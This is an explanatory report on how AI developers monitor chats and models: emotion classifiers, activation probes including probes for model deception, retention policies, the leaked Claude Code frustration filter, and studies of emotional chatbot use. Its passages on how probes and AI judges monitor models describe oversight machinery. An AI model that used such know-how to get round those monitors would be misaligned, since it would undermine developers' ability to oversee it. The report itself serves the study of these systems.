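# Limits on AI Developers Monitoring Users' Emotions and Models' Internal States

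## What developers can monitor in a conversation with an AI system

An AI chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude runs on servers that its developer controls or rents, so everything a user types or says to it passes through the developer's systems. Developers scan these conversations for signs of danger or abuse, store them, and let staff read some of them. They have also begun to measure the internal activity of the model, the trained network that writes the replies. Some of this monitoring involves emotion inference, which means concluding what a person feels from their words, voice or behaviour. Some of it checks only the model, for instance for deception. People disagree about the limits of both kinds, because scanning can bring help to someone in a crisis but also leaves a record of the crisis.

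People tell chatbots a great deal. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compares the policies and settings of five chatbots. It cites a 2024 Deloitte survey in which 62% of US users of generative AI were willing to discuss personal medical topics with a chatbot, and a UK study in which 76% of participants lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks.

A user who types "I can't do this any more" at two in the morning may be thinking of suicide, but may also be a nurse after a double shift or a student stuck on a problem set. Developers can use several kinds of tool to monitor the message as it passes through a deployed system, though no developer is known to run all of them on every chat.

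### Text and voice

The crudest tool is a blocklist, which checks the text against a list of terms. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* includes blocklists among the company's automated methods, along with classifiers, reasoning models and hash-matching (comparing a file's digital fingerprint with those of known prohibited material). A keyword filter matches only characters, so it would miss the late-night message, which contains no word that a sensible blocklist would include. A filter broad enough to flag that message would also flag complaints about spreadsheets. When a filter finds a match, the new record can be as small as the matching entry and the time.

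A classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "possible self-harm", to a message or conversation. Developers train it on labelled examples, so it can respond to phrasing and context. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, uses a small AI model that scans active conversations and triggers a banner pointing to helplines. Anthropic's suicide and self-harm protocol deliberately includes users who ask how to help someone else, and fiction in which suicide is a major theme. The label therefore does not establish that the user is suicidal. According to *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, Anthropic accepts these false positives (flags raised when the thing being detected is absent) because it would rather offer unneeded support than miss someone who could use it. Anthropic does not send the chat to the helpline.

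It is harder to establish how long Anthropic keeps the label. If automated systems flag a chat as breaking the usage policy, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* allows the text to be stored for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. Christakis calculates that a score from 2026 could therefore be kept until 2033, five years after the conversation is deleted. But those periods apply to policy violations, and a plea for help is not a violation. The document lists no separate period for the output of Anthropic's crisis detector.

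A second model can also review conversations. For self-harm, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers tuned to miss very few cases, then has a larger model called Safety Reasoner review what they flag. In some launches, this kind of reasoning has used up to 16% of total computing power. A related model that OpenAI released openly writes out its reasoning for developers to inspect. Written reasoning about whether a user intends to die reveals far more than a numerical score. Detection can also change the conversation itself. OpenAI (2025) described switching certain chats to a different model as part of updates meant to de-escalate them.

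A developer can observe more when the user speaks than when the user types. Christakis notes that a recording captures stress, hesitation and emotional state along with the words, and sometimes the voices of other people in the room. OpenAI keeps audio clips for as long as the chat stays in the user's history and schedules them for deletion within 30 days of the chat's removal, with exceptions for security and legal obligations. A developer that stores audio can analyse it later, even if it doesn't do so now.

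### Activations and probes

All of these tools work on the model's inputs or outputs. Other tools examine its internal activations. The model splits a message into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each of its many layers, represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. These contain information about the text so far, but nobody can read it just by looking at the numbers.

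A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input instead of text. To build one, a developer collects labeled examples, runs them through the model, saves the activations from a chosen layer, and fits weights that separate one label from the other. In use, the probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results, and compares the total with a threshold.

Suppose a model had only three activations per token (real ones have thousands), and a probe for distress had the weights 1.0, 0.5 and 0.8 and a threshold of 1.0. At the last token of "I can't do this any more" the activations are 0.5, −1.2 and 2.0:

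(1.0 × 0.5) + (0.5 × −1.2) + (0.8 × 2.0) = 0.5 − 0.6 + 1.6 = 1.5

The total exceeds 1.0, so the probe raises a flag. At the end of "I can't do this crossword" the activations might be 0.5, 0.4 and −0.5, which gives 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.3, so the probe doesn't raise a flag. Nothing in the arithmetic refers to distress, so the score's meaning comes entirely from the examples used to set the weights. If those examples were poor, the score will be too.

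A probe's result also depends on how it combines token scores. The simplest design averages them all. If the token that scored 1.5 appears in a passage with nine others that score 0.1 each, the average is 0.24, well under the threshold. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem at Google DeepMind, where probes trained on short inputs did badly on long ones. One of its remedies keeps the highest-scoring tokens instead of averaging, so that the rest of a long text does not hide a short harmful passage.

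A probe adds almost nothing to the cost of running a model, because the model has already computed its activations in order to answer. Kramár and colleagues got accuracy comparable to that of a full language model acting as classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. They also tried a cascade with two thresholds, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and a language model classifies those in between. When the language model handled about 8% of inputs, the cascade made fewer errors than either tool alone, although the error bars were wide. Google has since put probes into the public version of Gemini. These probes are meant to catch misuse such as help with cyberattacks, so none of these figures measures how well a probe would detect distress.

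Probes can also catch problems sooner than a review of the finished text can. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes probes that score every token as the model writes, early enough to interrupt a harmful reply. Khatri (2026), in *Undercurrent*, presents free software that adds this ability to the programs companies use to serve models. The operator chooses which activations to capture and which probe receives them. A probe can halt a reply before the next token, or run alongside the model without slowing the reply.

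The resulting record includes at least a score tied to a request, and possibly the captured activations. Whoever operates the serving system can see it. It is unclear how long the record is kept, even at companies that publish detailed retention schedules. Anthropic, for example, lists retention periods for chats, feedback and classification scores, but not for activations.

### Memory and human review

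Many chatbots also keep details from messages in a memory, a store of facts about the user that shapes later replies. *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, a 2025 study of six US developers by King, Klyman and colleagues, found such features at Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, with memory on by default in Microsoft's Copilot and in ChatGPT. Some systems save only what the user asks them to save, while others choose details themselves. An entry such as "exhausted, thinking of leaving job" would be a conclusion about the user's state that the model uses in every later chat. ChatGPT users can delete individual memories, which OpenAI lists separately from deleting a conversation.

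All five providers that Christakis compared also reserve the right to have staff or contractors read chats, and users typically cannot find out whether a particular chat was reviewed. Google disconnects reviewed Gemini chats from the user's account and keeps them for up to three years, even if the user deletes the original. This protects the user only partly, because intimate conversations often contain identifying names and circumstances. King and colleagues cite journalists who interviewed contractors reviewing chats for Meta and identified at least one user from the material.

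Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes stricter rules for organisations whose chats were previously not retained. The company bars staff from reading retained chats by default, limits review to a small approved group and logs every access in a record that reviewers cannot alter. These rules do not cover consumer accounts, where users presumably confide most often.

After reviewing a flagged conversation, a developer can escalate it by passing it to a human reviewer, a relative, an emergency service or the police. OpenAI's *US privacy policy*, updated in September 2026, allows the company to alert parents who have linked their account to a teenager's and to disclose information to authorities to protect safety.

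### One signal, several aims

Suppose a classifier flags a message as a possible sign of self-harm. The developer can use the flag to protect the user by showing a helpline, or to check the model by reviewing the quality of its replies in flagged chats. It can also use the flag as training material to improve the product, or use it to sell something.

Developers reuse signals collected for one of these aims to serve another, a practice called secondary use. According to Christakis, if Anthropic's safety classifiers flag a chat, the company may use it to improve its safety models even when the user has opted out of training. In the US advertising test that OpenAI began in February 2026, past chats and memories could influence which ads a user saw unless the user switched personalisation off. OpenAI excluded sensitive topics from the test and does not give advertisers the chats.

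The purpose of monitoring also determines how many mistakes are tolerable. A tool that protects users should miss few people in danger, so it will flag many who are fine. A mistaken flag does little harm if it only shows a banner that the user dismisses. If the developer keeps the flag for years or feeds it into another system, the same mistake becomes a false and sensitive statement about an identifiable person. A low threshold that makes sense for showing a banner therefore does not justify keeping or reusing the flags.

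### Why the user's state and the model's are hard to keep apart

Monitoring also differs in whether it targets the user's words, the user's feelings or intentions, or the model's internal state. A developer infers feelings and intentions from the words, and can get them wrong even with a perfect transcript. A developer can want to know about the model's internal state, such as whether it is about to deceive, without any interest in the user.

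A model computes its activations from the conversation, so they can contain information about the user's emotions. Representing a user's despair helps the model respond well, and a probe can detect that representation. A high score for despair might reflect the user, a character in a story the user is writing, or the tone of the reply the model is preparing. Researchers have tested how much such probes reveal about users. Anthropic has also studied emotion vectors, which are directions in the activations associated with concepts such as "desperate". The presence of these vectors does not show that the model feels anything.

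Existing probes of a model's internal states can monitor the user as well as the model. The probe that Kramár and colleagues built measures activity inside Gemini, but it was trained on users' prompts labeled as attacks or harmless, so it classifies the user's request. Khatri lists deception, harmful intent and toxicity among the things that probes detect. The same software can run all of these probes, although deception would ordinarily be the model's, harmful intent would be the user's, and toxicity could be either's.

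A developer could install a probe for desperation solely to catch a model that misbehaves under pressure. A distressed user's late-night message might trigger it, and the log would then contain a conversation number, a time and a high desperation score. Anyone who could match the number to an account would have a record of that user's apparent distress, even though the probe was meant to monitor the model. Measuring only while the model writes its reply would make the score reflect the user's emotions less, but some effect would remain because the model's activations during the reply also depend on everything the user said before.

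### What privacy policies allow by default

King and colleagues analysed 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six companies appeared to train their models on consumers' chats by default, though for Amazon the evidence was a notice in the chat window. Only Microsoft described removing identifying and sensitive details from chats before training. Business customers' data is usually excluded from training by default. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on individuals' chats unless they opt out, but does not train on business data unless the customer opts in.

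Opting out often has a catch. The table shows the position that Christakis found in February 2026.

| Service | Training on chats by default | Catch in the controls | Ads in the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | Rating a reply can make the whole conversation available for training despite an opt-out | US test on the Free and Go plans |
| Gemini | Generally yes, while "Keep Activity" is on | Turning it off also stops the saving of chats to history | None |
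| Claude | Yes, since September 2025 | Allowing training extends storage from 30 days to as much as five years, unless the user deletes the chat | None |
| Grok | Yes | Rating a reply has the same effect as in ChatGPT | None disclosed |
| DeepSeek | Policy permits training; default unclear | Route for opting out unclear | None disclosed |

The rating rule could easily apply to the writer of the late-night message. Someone who has opted out of training but clicks thumbs-down on a clumsy answer may share the entire conversation with the developer.

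By September 2026, OpenAI's US policy provided for ads to Free and Go users. In the policy, OpenAI also reserves the right to monitor any content on its services to prevent misuse, and to use personal data to prevent harm to users or others. But it states that it does not process sensitive data "for the purpose of inferring characteristics about you". This statement appears among disclosures for US state privacy laws and probably has a legal meaning narrower than the everyday one, which would seem to cover flagging a user for possible self-harm.

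Temporary or incognito modes keep a chat out of the history and out of training. Christakis notes, however, that providers generally still keep such chats for a short time and allow access to them for security and abuse prevention. OpenAI deletes temporary chats within 30 days unless it has safety or legal reasons to keep them longer.

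## Whether emotions can be detected from faces, voices and words

A log entry that marks a user as distressed is only as reliable as the inference behind it. Psychologists have tested this kind of inference most thoroughly on faces. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviews the evidence for what it calls the common view that people scowl when angry, smile when happy and so on, regularly enough for an observer to infer the feeling from the face. The review concentrates on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, which are by far the most studied emotions.

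### Faces

Most experiments on facial expression measure how often angry people scowl. Software that infers anger from a scowl depends instead on how often scowling people are angry. The two rates can differ widely, partly because the second also depends on how common anger is.

Barrett and colleagues therefore set four tests. A scowl is a reliable sign of anger if angry people usually scowl, and a specific one if people who aren't angry rarely do. It generalises if both hold across studies, situations and cultures. It is valid if independent evidence confirms that the scowling people were angry. For reliability and specificity, they treat rates of 70% to 90% as strong support for the common view, 40% to 69% as moderate and 20% to 39% as weak.

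Reliability was weak. The review draws on a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, in which the expected face appeared in 22% of emotional episodes on average, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. Specificity is largely unknown, because most studies never reported how often the face appeared without the emotion. This is a serious gap, because a scowl can't help distinguish angry people from people who are concentrating if 22 out of 100 in each group scowl.

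Some single studies show that an expression can fail to be specific to one emotion. In two field studies, only 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 winning judo fighters showed a Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes. Psychologists long took this smile as a mark of genuine happiness, but whether a winner was interacting with an audience predicted it better than how happy the winner reported feeling.

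How much people agree on the emotion a face shows depends heavily on the study's method. When researchers give people a short list of emotion words to match to posed faces, agreement is usually moderate to strong in industrialised countries. It drops when people choose their own words. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea read the wide-eyed, gasping face that supposedly shows fear as a threat to attack. Much emotion software resembles the short-list experiment because it has to pick from labels its developer supplied, so it will mislabel a confused user if "confused" is not on the list.

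Validity is the hardest to establish, because no known bodily measurement identifies an emotion. When someone is angry, for instance, their skin's electrical conductance can rise, fall or stay the same. Researchers rely instead on people's own reports or on observers' judgements, so Barrett and colleagues advise reading "accuracy" as "agreement" in most such studies. They conclude that commercial systems detect facial movements but cannot establish from those movements what someone feels. Recital 44 of the EU AI Act cites similar doubts.

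### The case for common expressions

Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, reported similar meta-analyses. An emotion and its complete predicted expression occurred together at an average rate of 0.13, or 0.23 when partial expressions also counted. The intensities of the emotion and the expression had an average correlation of 0.30. They concluded that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted expressions.

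Witkower, Rule and Tracy, who defend the view that emotions have common expressions, drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023). They pointed out that the association is up to 1.5 times the size of the average effect in social psychology, and argued that it would have been larger if the analysis had included more studies, such as those comparing the same person at different moments.

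The two positions can be reconciled. A correlation of 0.30 is substantial for psychology and shows that faces carry some information about feelings. But its square is 0.09, so one measure accounts for about 9% of the variation in the other. That is enough to establish a link across thousands of people, but far too little to conclude from their face that a particular person is sad.

Other defenders have moved away from the idea that six emotions each have a fixed facial expression. Cowen, Sauter, Tracy and Keltner, whose article accompanied the 2019 review, proposed that people express more than 20 emotions, using the voice and body as well as the face. According to the Association for Psychological Science's summary of *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, they also accept that expression varies with culture and situation. Keltner and Cordaro conceded in Emotion Researcher's *Debate* that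 some emotions have no distinct facial expression.

Large video studies have since strengthened the defenders' case. In *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (2020), Cowen and colleagues applied machine learning to real-world behaviour and found the pattern the title describes. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analysed 45,231 reaction videos from North America, Europe and Japan and identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences. These results count against any claim that faces are uninformative, but they don't show that a single face can be read reliably. Even if an expression tends to appear at weddings everywhere, it is poor evidence of what a particular guest feels.

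Context also affects which emotions people see in a face. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions*, actors posed for photographs in response to detailed scenarios. They portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate reliability and specificity, and viewers judged a photograph differently when they saw the scenario with it.

Barrett and colleagues suggest that emotions might still be detected by combining many weak signals from the same person. These include facial movement, posture, gait, tone of voice, bodily changes and gaze, along with where the person is and who else is there. This raises a privacy problem, because the inference becomes more valid only as the developer collects more about the user.

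### What carries over to voice and text

Chatbot developers work mainly with text and, increasingly, with speech. The 22% figure doesn't cover either, since it measures how often facial muscles form a particular pattern. But the objection about specificity still applies, because people swear in delight as well as in anger and may raise their voices only because a room is noisy. Generality is also a problem, because cultures and dialects differ in how directly people express feeling and in what counts as a joke. A developer that trains a classifier on speech or text still needs some way of knowing what the speaker or writer felt.

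In text, a user can state a feeling and its cause outright, as in "I'm furious with my sister for selling the house", which no scowl could convey. Barrett and colleagues criticise face-reading software for ignoring context, whereas a chatbot may have the earlier conversation and perhaps months of stored memories.

Even an explicit statement can mislead. "I'm fine" is often untrue, and "I'm dead" can mean that something was funny. A user might type "I want to disappear" as a plea for help, or as a line in a novel or a role-play. Context can distinguish these cases only if the user has supplied it, and someone who pastes one paragraph of a story into a new chat hasn't supplied it.

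### Tests on voice

In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) tested whether models trained on observers' ratings of speakers' emotions can predict what the speakers themselves report. They trained audio and language models on podcast speech that observers had rated for activation (calm to excited) and valence (negative to positive), then tested the models on two other collections of English speech in which speakers had rated their own emotions.

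Their measure was the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC), which is 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 for none. For two sets of ratings x and y it is:

CCC = 2 × covariance(x, y) ÷ [variance(x) + variance(y) + (mean of x − mean of y)²]

The last term lowers the score of a model whose predictions are consistently too high or too low. Suppose a speaker's ratings are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and a model predicts 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. The ordinary correlation is 1, because every prediction is too high by the same amount. The covariance and both variances are 0.05 and the means differ by 0.2, so the CCC is 0.10 ÷ 0.14, or about 0.71.

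One of the test collections, MuSE, contains 273 unscripted monologues of about two minutes each. Speakers rated their feelings immediately after each one. The table shows the scores on MuSE for a model given the audio and a model given the transcript.

| Model | Emotion measure | CCC with outside observers | CCC with the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio (WavLM) | Activation | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Audio (WavLM) | Valence | 0.42 | 0.26 |
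| Transcript (Longformer) | Activation | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Transcript (Longformer) | Valence | 0.62 | 0.32 |

The audio model could predict fairly well how excited a speaker would sound to other people, but it could barely predict how excited the speaker reported being. The comparison is imperfect because observers rated short segments and speakers rated whole monologues, but averaging the model's predictions over each monologue didn't help. The human observers did no better than the model. On the segments, the concordance correlation coefficient between their ratings and the speakers' was −0.04 for activation and 0.30 for valence. The models had been trained on labels that also agreed poorly with speakers' reports.

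Scores were higher on IEMOCAP, a collection of acted conversations, where the audio model reached 0.53 for activation and 0.42 for valence against the speakers' ratings of their own emotions. The speakers made these ratings after watching recordings of themselves, which El-Tawil and colleagues think probably explains some of the closer agreement. Because the speakers were partly judging what an outsider could also see and hear, the IEMOCAP result is weaker evidence that software can detect what people feel as they speak.

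The finding most relevant to intimate conversations is that a language model, gpt-oss-20B, predicted valence better when it rated the content as more personally significant. El-Tawil and colleagues had the model score each sample from 1 to 5 for how much its content mattered to the speaker. At level 5, its valence predictions reached a CCC of 0.8 on MuSE and 0.7 on IEMOCAP. At levels 1 and 2, the CCC was near zero on MuSE and about 0.25 on IEMOCAP.

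Emotion inference may therefore work best on the conversations that users most want to keep private. The evidence is preliminary, since a language model assigned the significance scores and the researchers checked only a random 10% of them for obvious errors. Valence is also a coarse measure, because a correct prediction of "very negative" does not show whether the user is grieving, enraged or at risk of suicide.

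### Tests on text

*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used writers' own labels as the correct ones for emotions in text. The researchers collected 729 social media posts from 123 US users, who marked which of 27 emotions each of their posts expressed, or chose "neutral". Six other people labelled each post. Three of them matched the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of those traits. Five language models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also labelled the posts, and the researchers took the models' majority vote.

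Averaged across emotions, the models had a precision of 0.38, meaning that authors agreed with 38% of the labels the models assigned. Their recall was 0.50, so they found half of the emotions that authors had reported. The models' F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.40, higher than the 0.32 for human annotators who shared the author's background and the 0.28 for those who did not. Newer models may well score higher.

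The models' advantage did not extend to grief and sadness, which are among the emotions a crisis detector most needs to recognise. Annotators with the author's background did as well as the models or better on both. Telling the models the author's age, gender and race made little difference.

Li and colleagues had too few participants to compare particular demographic groups. Their participants all lived in the US, and El-Tawil and colleagues used only English speech, so neither study shows how much performance falls in other languages or particular English dialects. A developer with users worldwide would need to measure that separately.

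Annotators and models agreed almost perfectly with authors who used explicit words such as "happy" or "thank you". They did badly when the text gave few cues, as when an author introduced a pet dove and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism. Posts from Reddit discussions often lost their meaning without the rest of the thread. Some authors labelled posts full of emotional language "neutral", which suggests that strong wording can be a stylistic habit.

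Even these labels are an imperfect record of what people felt. The people who wrote the posts marked the emotions they believed each post expressed, sometimes months after writing it, and a person can express an emotion without feeling it. Some answers also looked careless, but Li and colleagues kept them because nobody else can check a person's report of a private feeling.

### Why agreement with annotators is not enough

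Many emotion datasets don't include the writers' own reports of what they felt. Paid readers supply the labels used to train and test the classifier. A high score therefore shows that the classifier can predict how readers would interpret a message.

Li and colleagues give the example "I love morning classes". If every annotator reads it as joy and the classifier also outputs joy, its answer counts as correct, even if the writer was being sarcastic. More annotators wouldn't help, because they would all have the same ambiguous sentence.

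A classifier's reported accuracy can be much higher than its agreement with what people felt. Suppose annotators label 100 messages as "distressed" or "not distressed", and their labels match what the writers felt in 60 cases. A classifier agrees with the annotators on 90 of the 100, so the developer reports 90% accuracy. The classifier could match what the writers felt on as few as 50 messages, if all 10 disagreements are on messages the annotators labelled correctly, or as many as 70, if all 10 are on messages they mislabelled.

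Agreement between judges can add to the false confidence. The language models that Li and colleagues tested generally agreed with one another more than the human annotators did, but still missed half of what the writers reported. Earlier speech studies cited by El-Tawil and colleagues found that human observers also agreed more with each other than with the speaker. A developer that has a second model confirm the first model's label may learn only that both interpreted the message the same way.

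Readers' impressions are the right measure for some purposes, such as judging whether a chatbot's reply sounds cold. But a developer that records "user is distressed" is making a claim about the user, and needs evidence from users to support it.

### The frustration filter in Claude Code

Anthropic revealed a much cruder detector when it accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant, on 31 March 2026. The company had included an internal debugging file in a routine update, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). Kim (2026), in *The Claude Code Source Leak*, an analysis posted on the day of the leak, noted that developers had copied the package widely before Anthropic withdrew it.

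One file, userPromptKeywords.ts, contained a regular expression, a flexible form of keyword filter. Readers reproduced it in the comments on Slashdot's *Claude Code Leak Reveals a 'Stealth' Mode for GenAI Code Contributions* (2026). It matches abbreviations such as "wtf", single words such as "awful" and "horrible", and phrases such as "so frustrating", "this sucks" and "piece of junk". It matches some words only in combination, such as "useless" after a particular swear word.

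The table applies that pattern to some sample messages. The second comes from a Slashdot commenter and the others are invented.

| Message | Match? | Plausible state of the user |
|---|---|---|
| "this sucks, it deleted my tests again" | Yes | Frustrated |
| "wtf! It is working!" | Yes | Delighted |
| "find every review that contains 'so frustrating'" | Yes | Neutral, quoting other people |
| "This is the fourth time I have asked for the same fix" | No | Frustrated but polite |
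| "Esto no funciona y estoy harto" (Spanish: "This doesn't work and I'm fed up") | No | Frustrated |
| "I can't do this any more" | No | Unclear, possibly in crisis |

When the pattern matched, the program appears to have recorded the value "is_negative: true" in its usage data. Tangermann's *Claude Leak Shows That Anthropic Is Tracking Users' Vulgar Language* quotes posts by the developer Rahat Chowdhury describing this. According to a blog post by the software vendor Agnost AI, the value was part of an analytics event sent for every user message. The keyword list in that post differs slightly from the pattern on Slashdot, with "terrible" and "useless" appearing on their own, so the exact wording of the pattern is less certain than the general design.

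Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, confirmed in a reply to Chowdhury that the filter is one of the signals Anthropic uses to judge whether people are having a good experience. He said the team displays it on a dashboard named after a swear word. Chowdhury also found a fuller mood classifier that ran only for Anthropic employees. When it classified an employee as frustrated, it prompted them to share the transcript.

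Accounts differ on whether a match changed how Claude behaved. Some Slashdot commenters supposed that the model would become more soothing or try harder after a user swore, but they pointed to no code that does this. Kim and Chowdhury, who had examined the code, concluded that the filter only logs the match. In Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*, Kim called it a "product health metric" and noted that a regular expression costs almost nothing to run, while a language model would be expensive at Claude Code's scale. Their reading is the best evidence available, but the leaked code was for the program that runs on the user's computer, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic's servers use the flag later.

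Cherny also did not say in his reply how long Anthropic keeps the flags, whether staff can trace one to an account, or whether any other team uses them. Anthropic did not respond to Scientific American's request for comment. Even a signal this simple could be used for other purposes. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital rights group, told the magazine that how a company uses such a signal is a separate governance question from how it makes the prediction.

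The filter is a poor guide to any one user's feelings, but it could still help Anthropic compare software releases. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 messages match before an update and 35 match after it. If about five matches in each period come from people celebrating, the increase still suggests that the update annoyed users. The comparison works only if the mix of users stays roughly the same. If the update attracts thousands of customers who write in Japanese, the match rate will fall even if users are no happier.

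## Studies that measured emotion across millions of chats

To study how many users confide in a chatbot or come to depend on it, OpenAI and Anthropic have had language models label millions of conversations. Counting swear words can show that an update annoyed people, but it can't measure confiding or dependence. Much of this work is aggregate analysis, which is monitoring that reports patterns across many conversations and is designed not to single out a user.

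### Emotional use of ChatGPT

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran about 36 million automated classifications on more than 3 million conversations. Each of their 25 classifiers is a prompt with one question for a language model, such as whether the user is seeking emotional support or whether the chatbot calls the user by a pet name. The model answers yes, no or unsure. The prompt includes an instruction to ignore fiction that the user wants help writing.

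Five broad classifiers check a whole conversation for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-doubt or dependence on the chatbot. The other 20 are narrower and run only if a related broad classifier has flagged the conversation, which saves computation on chats with no emotional content. Twelve of the narrower classifiers examine the user's messages, six examine the chatbot's, and two examine the exchange between them.

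The researchers focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk with ChatGPT aloud. They compared randomly chosen users with "power users", who had ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day. The classifiers used English transcripts, and no person read the chats.

Emotional use was very unevenly spread. Among about 6,000 power users, most rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. Over three months, rates stayed flat or fell for most users but rose for a small group.

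Phang and colleagues tried each classifier on a small set of internal examples and compared the labels with a survey. Only about 400 of the 4,076 respondents had chats suitable for the comparison. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the broad classifiers more often. This supports using the labels to compare groups, but it doesn't show that any single label is right, because the survey questions were about attitudes to ChatGPT, not feelings in a particular chat. Phang and colleagues call the labels descriptive statistics, not precise accounts of individual conversations.

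### The randomised trial

In a preliminary sample of 398,707 chats, most classifiers flagged voice conversations three to ten times as often as text ones. Monitoring could not show whether voice makes people more emotional, because users choose whether to speak or type.

OpenAI and MIT therefore ran a 28-day trial. They recruited 2,539 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and 981 completed the trial. The researchers randomly assigned each person a format (engaging voice, neutral voice or text) and a type of topic (personal, practical or no set topic). Unlike the power users, participants had explicitly agreed to have their individual data analysed.

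People assigned to voice were not clearly more emotional in what they said or wrote than people assigned to text. The large gap between voice and text users on the live platform probably arose because people who wanted emotional contact chose voice. A developer that relied only on its monitoring could easily have concluded that the voice feature caused the gap.

On average, participants were less lonely at the end of the month but socialised less with other people. Those who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier and socialised less. The correlation between time spent and change in socialising was −0.217, so time accounts for about 5% of the variation. The researchers didn't assign how long people used ChatGPT beyond the daily minimum, so heavy use may result from isolation as much as cause it. There was also no comparison group without a chatbot, so the average changes can't be attributed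 to ChatGPT.

Phang and colleagues ran the classifiers on the trial's 31,857 conversations and counted a whole conversation as flagged if any message in it was flagged. This made long chats more likely to be flagged by mistake, so heavy users would look more emotional even if they weren't. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages, and its errors are independent, a chat of 100 messages has a 63% chance of at least one false positive (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

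As a check, they calculated the chance that a random sample of K messages from a conversation would include a flagged one. For a conversation with N messages, of which m are flagged, the adjusted score is:

1 − C(N − m, K) ÷ C(N, K)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With one flagged message in 100 and K = 10, the score is 0.1 instead of 1. The heaviest users' scores fell somewhat after the adjustment, but the overall pattern remained.

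### Clio, Anthropic's aggregate method

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes the system Anthropic built to study usage without having staff read the chats. Suppose a nurse types "I can't do this any more" after a double shift, and the conversation is included in the system's sample. Claude reads the conversation and extracts facets, which are attributes such as its language, length and topic. The prompt forbids names, places and other identifying details, so Claude might record the topic as "The user asked for help coping with exhaustion at work".

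Clio converts that sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and an algorithm called k-means groups it with similar sentences from other chats. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or accounts. A larger model then reads a sample of the sentences in each remaining group and writes a title and short description. Finally, another model removes any group whose description contains private information. An analyst would see the nurse only as one of many people under a title such as "Seek support for burnout".

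Tamkin and colleagues tested the privacy of this process on 5,000 real conversations. About 10% of the raw chats contained information that could identify a person or a small group. That fell to about 1.5% after the first summary and to zero in the final group descriptions. An AI auditor made these judgements, and it had scored 98% on a test set built for the purpose. To test accuracy, the team generated 19,476 artificial chats on known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, though artificial chats are presumably tidier than real ones.

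Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) applied Clio to about 4.5 million conversations. It classed 131,484 of them, or 2.9%, as affective, meaning that people had come for emotional or psychological reasons, such as to get advice, coaching, counselling or companionship. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations. Claude resisted something the user said or asked for in fewer than 10% of supportive chats, usually for safety reasons, such as when a user requested dangerous weight-loss advice.

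Anthropic also compared users' first three messages with their last three and found that the tone usually became slightly more positive. But people often begin by laying out a problem and then discuss it in calmer language, so the shift could occur even if the chat didn't help them. The analysis measured what people wrote, and Anthropic did not claim it showed how they felt.

A bigger limitation is that Anthropic analysed conversations, not users. A rate of 2.9% could mean that most people occasionally ask for support, or that a few people do so every night. Only the second pattern would suggest dependence. Anthropic also left out extreme usage, where Phang and colleagues found emotional use concentrated.

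A later Anthropic analysis covered one million conversations. According to the University of Michigan, about 6% of them sought personal advice, most often on health and wellness (27%) or careers (26%). The category also includes questions about personal finance and job offers, so the 6% figure isn't evidence that emotional use doubled.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it had let three outside groups study Claude usage with Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. A laboratory at the University of Oxford examined how people feel while using Claude. In its early results, warmth from Claude correlated with positive feeling from users, and refusals or disagreement correlated with pushback. These correlations don't show what caused what, and a cheerful user might be prompting the warmth.

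The privacy protections made such results harder to verify. The outside researchers wrote questions for Claude to answer about each chat. A badly worded question could put conversations in misleading categories, and the researchers couldn't read the chats to catch the mistake. Anthropic had them practise on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, but some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on real Claude chats.

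### AI judges that look for misbehaviour

OpenAI has also used signs of emotion to find faults in ChatGPT, as Sheahan (2026) explained in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*. Reasoning models, which OpenAI calls AI judges, review past conversations only from users whose settings allow their data to improve its models. A judge looks for signs that the user's mood worsened, including subtle shifts in tone, and then considers whether something ChatGPT did might have caused it. The judges quote passages as evidence, and OpenAI groups their findings to identify common faults.

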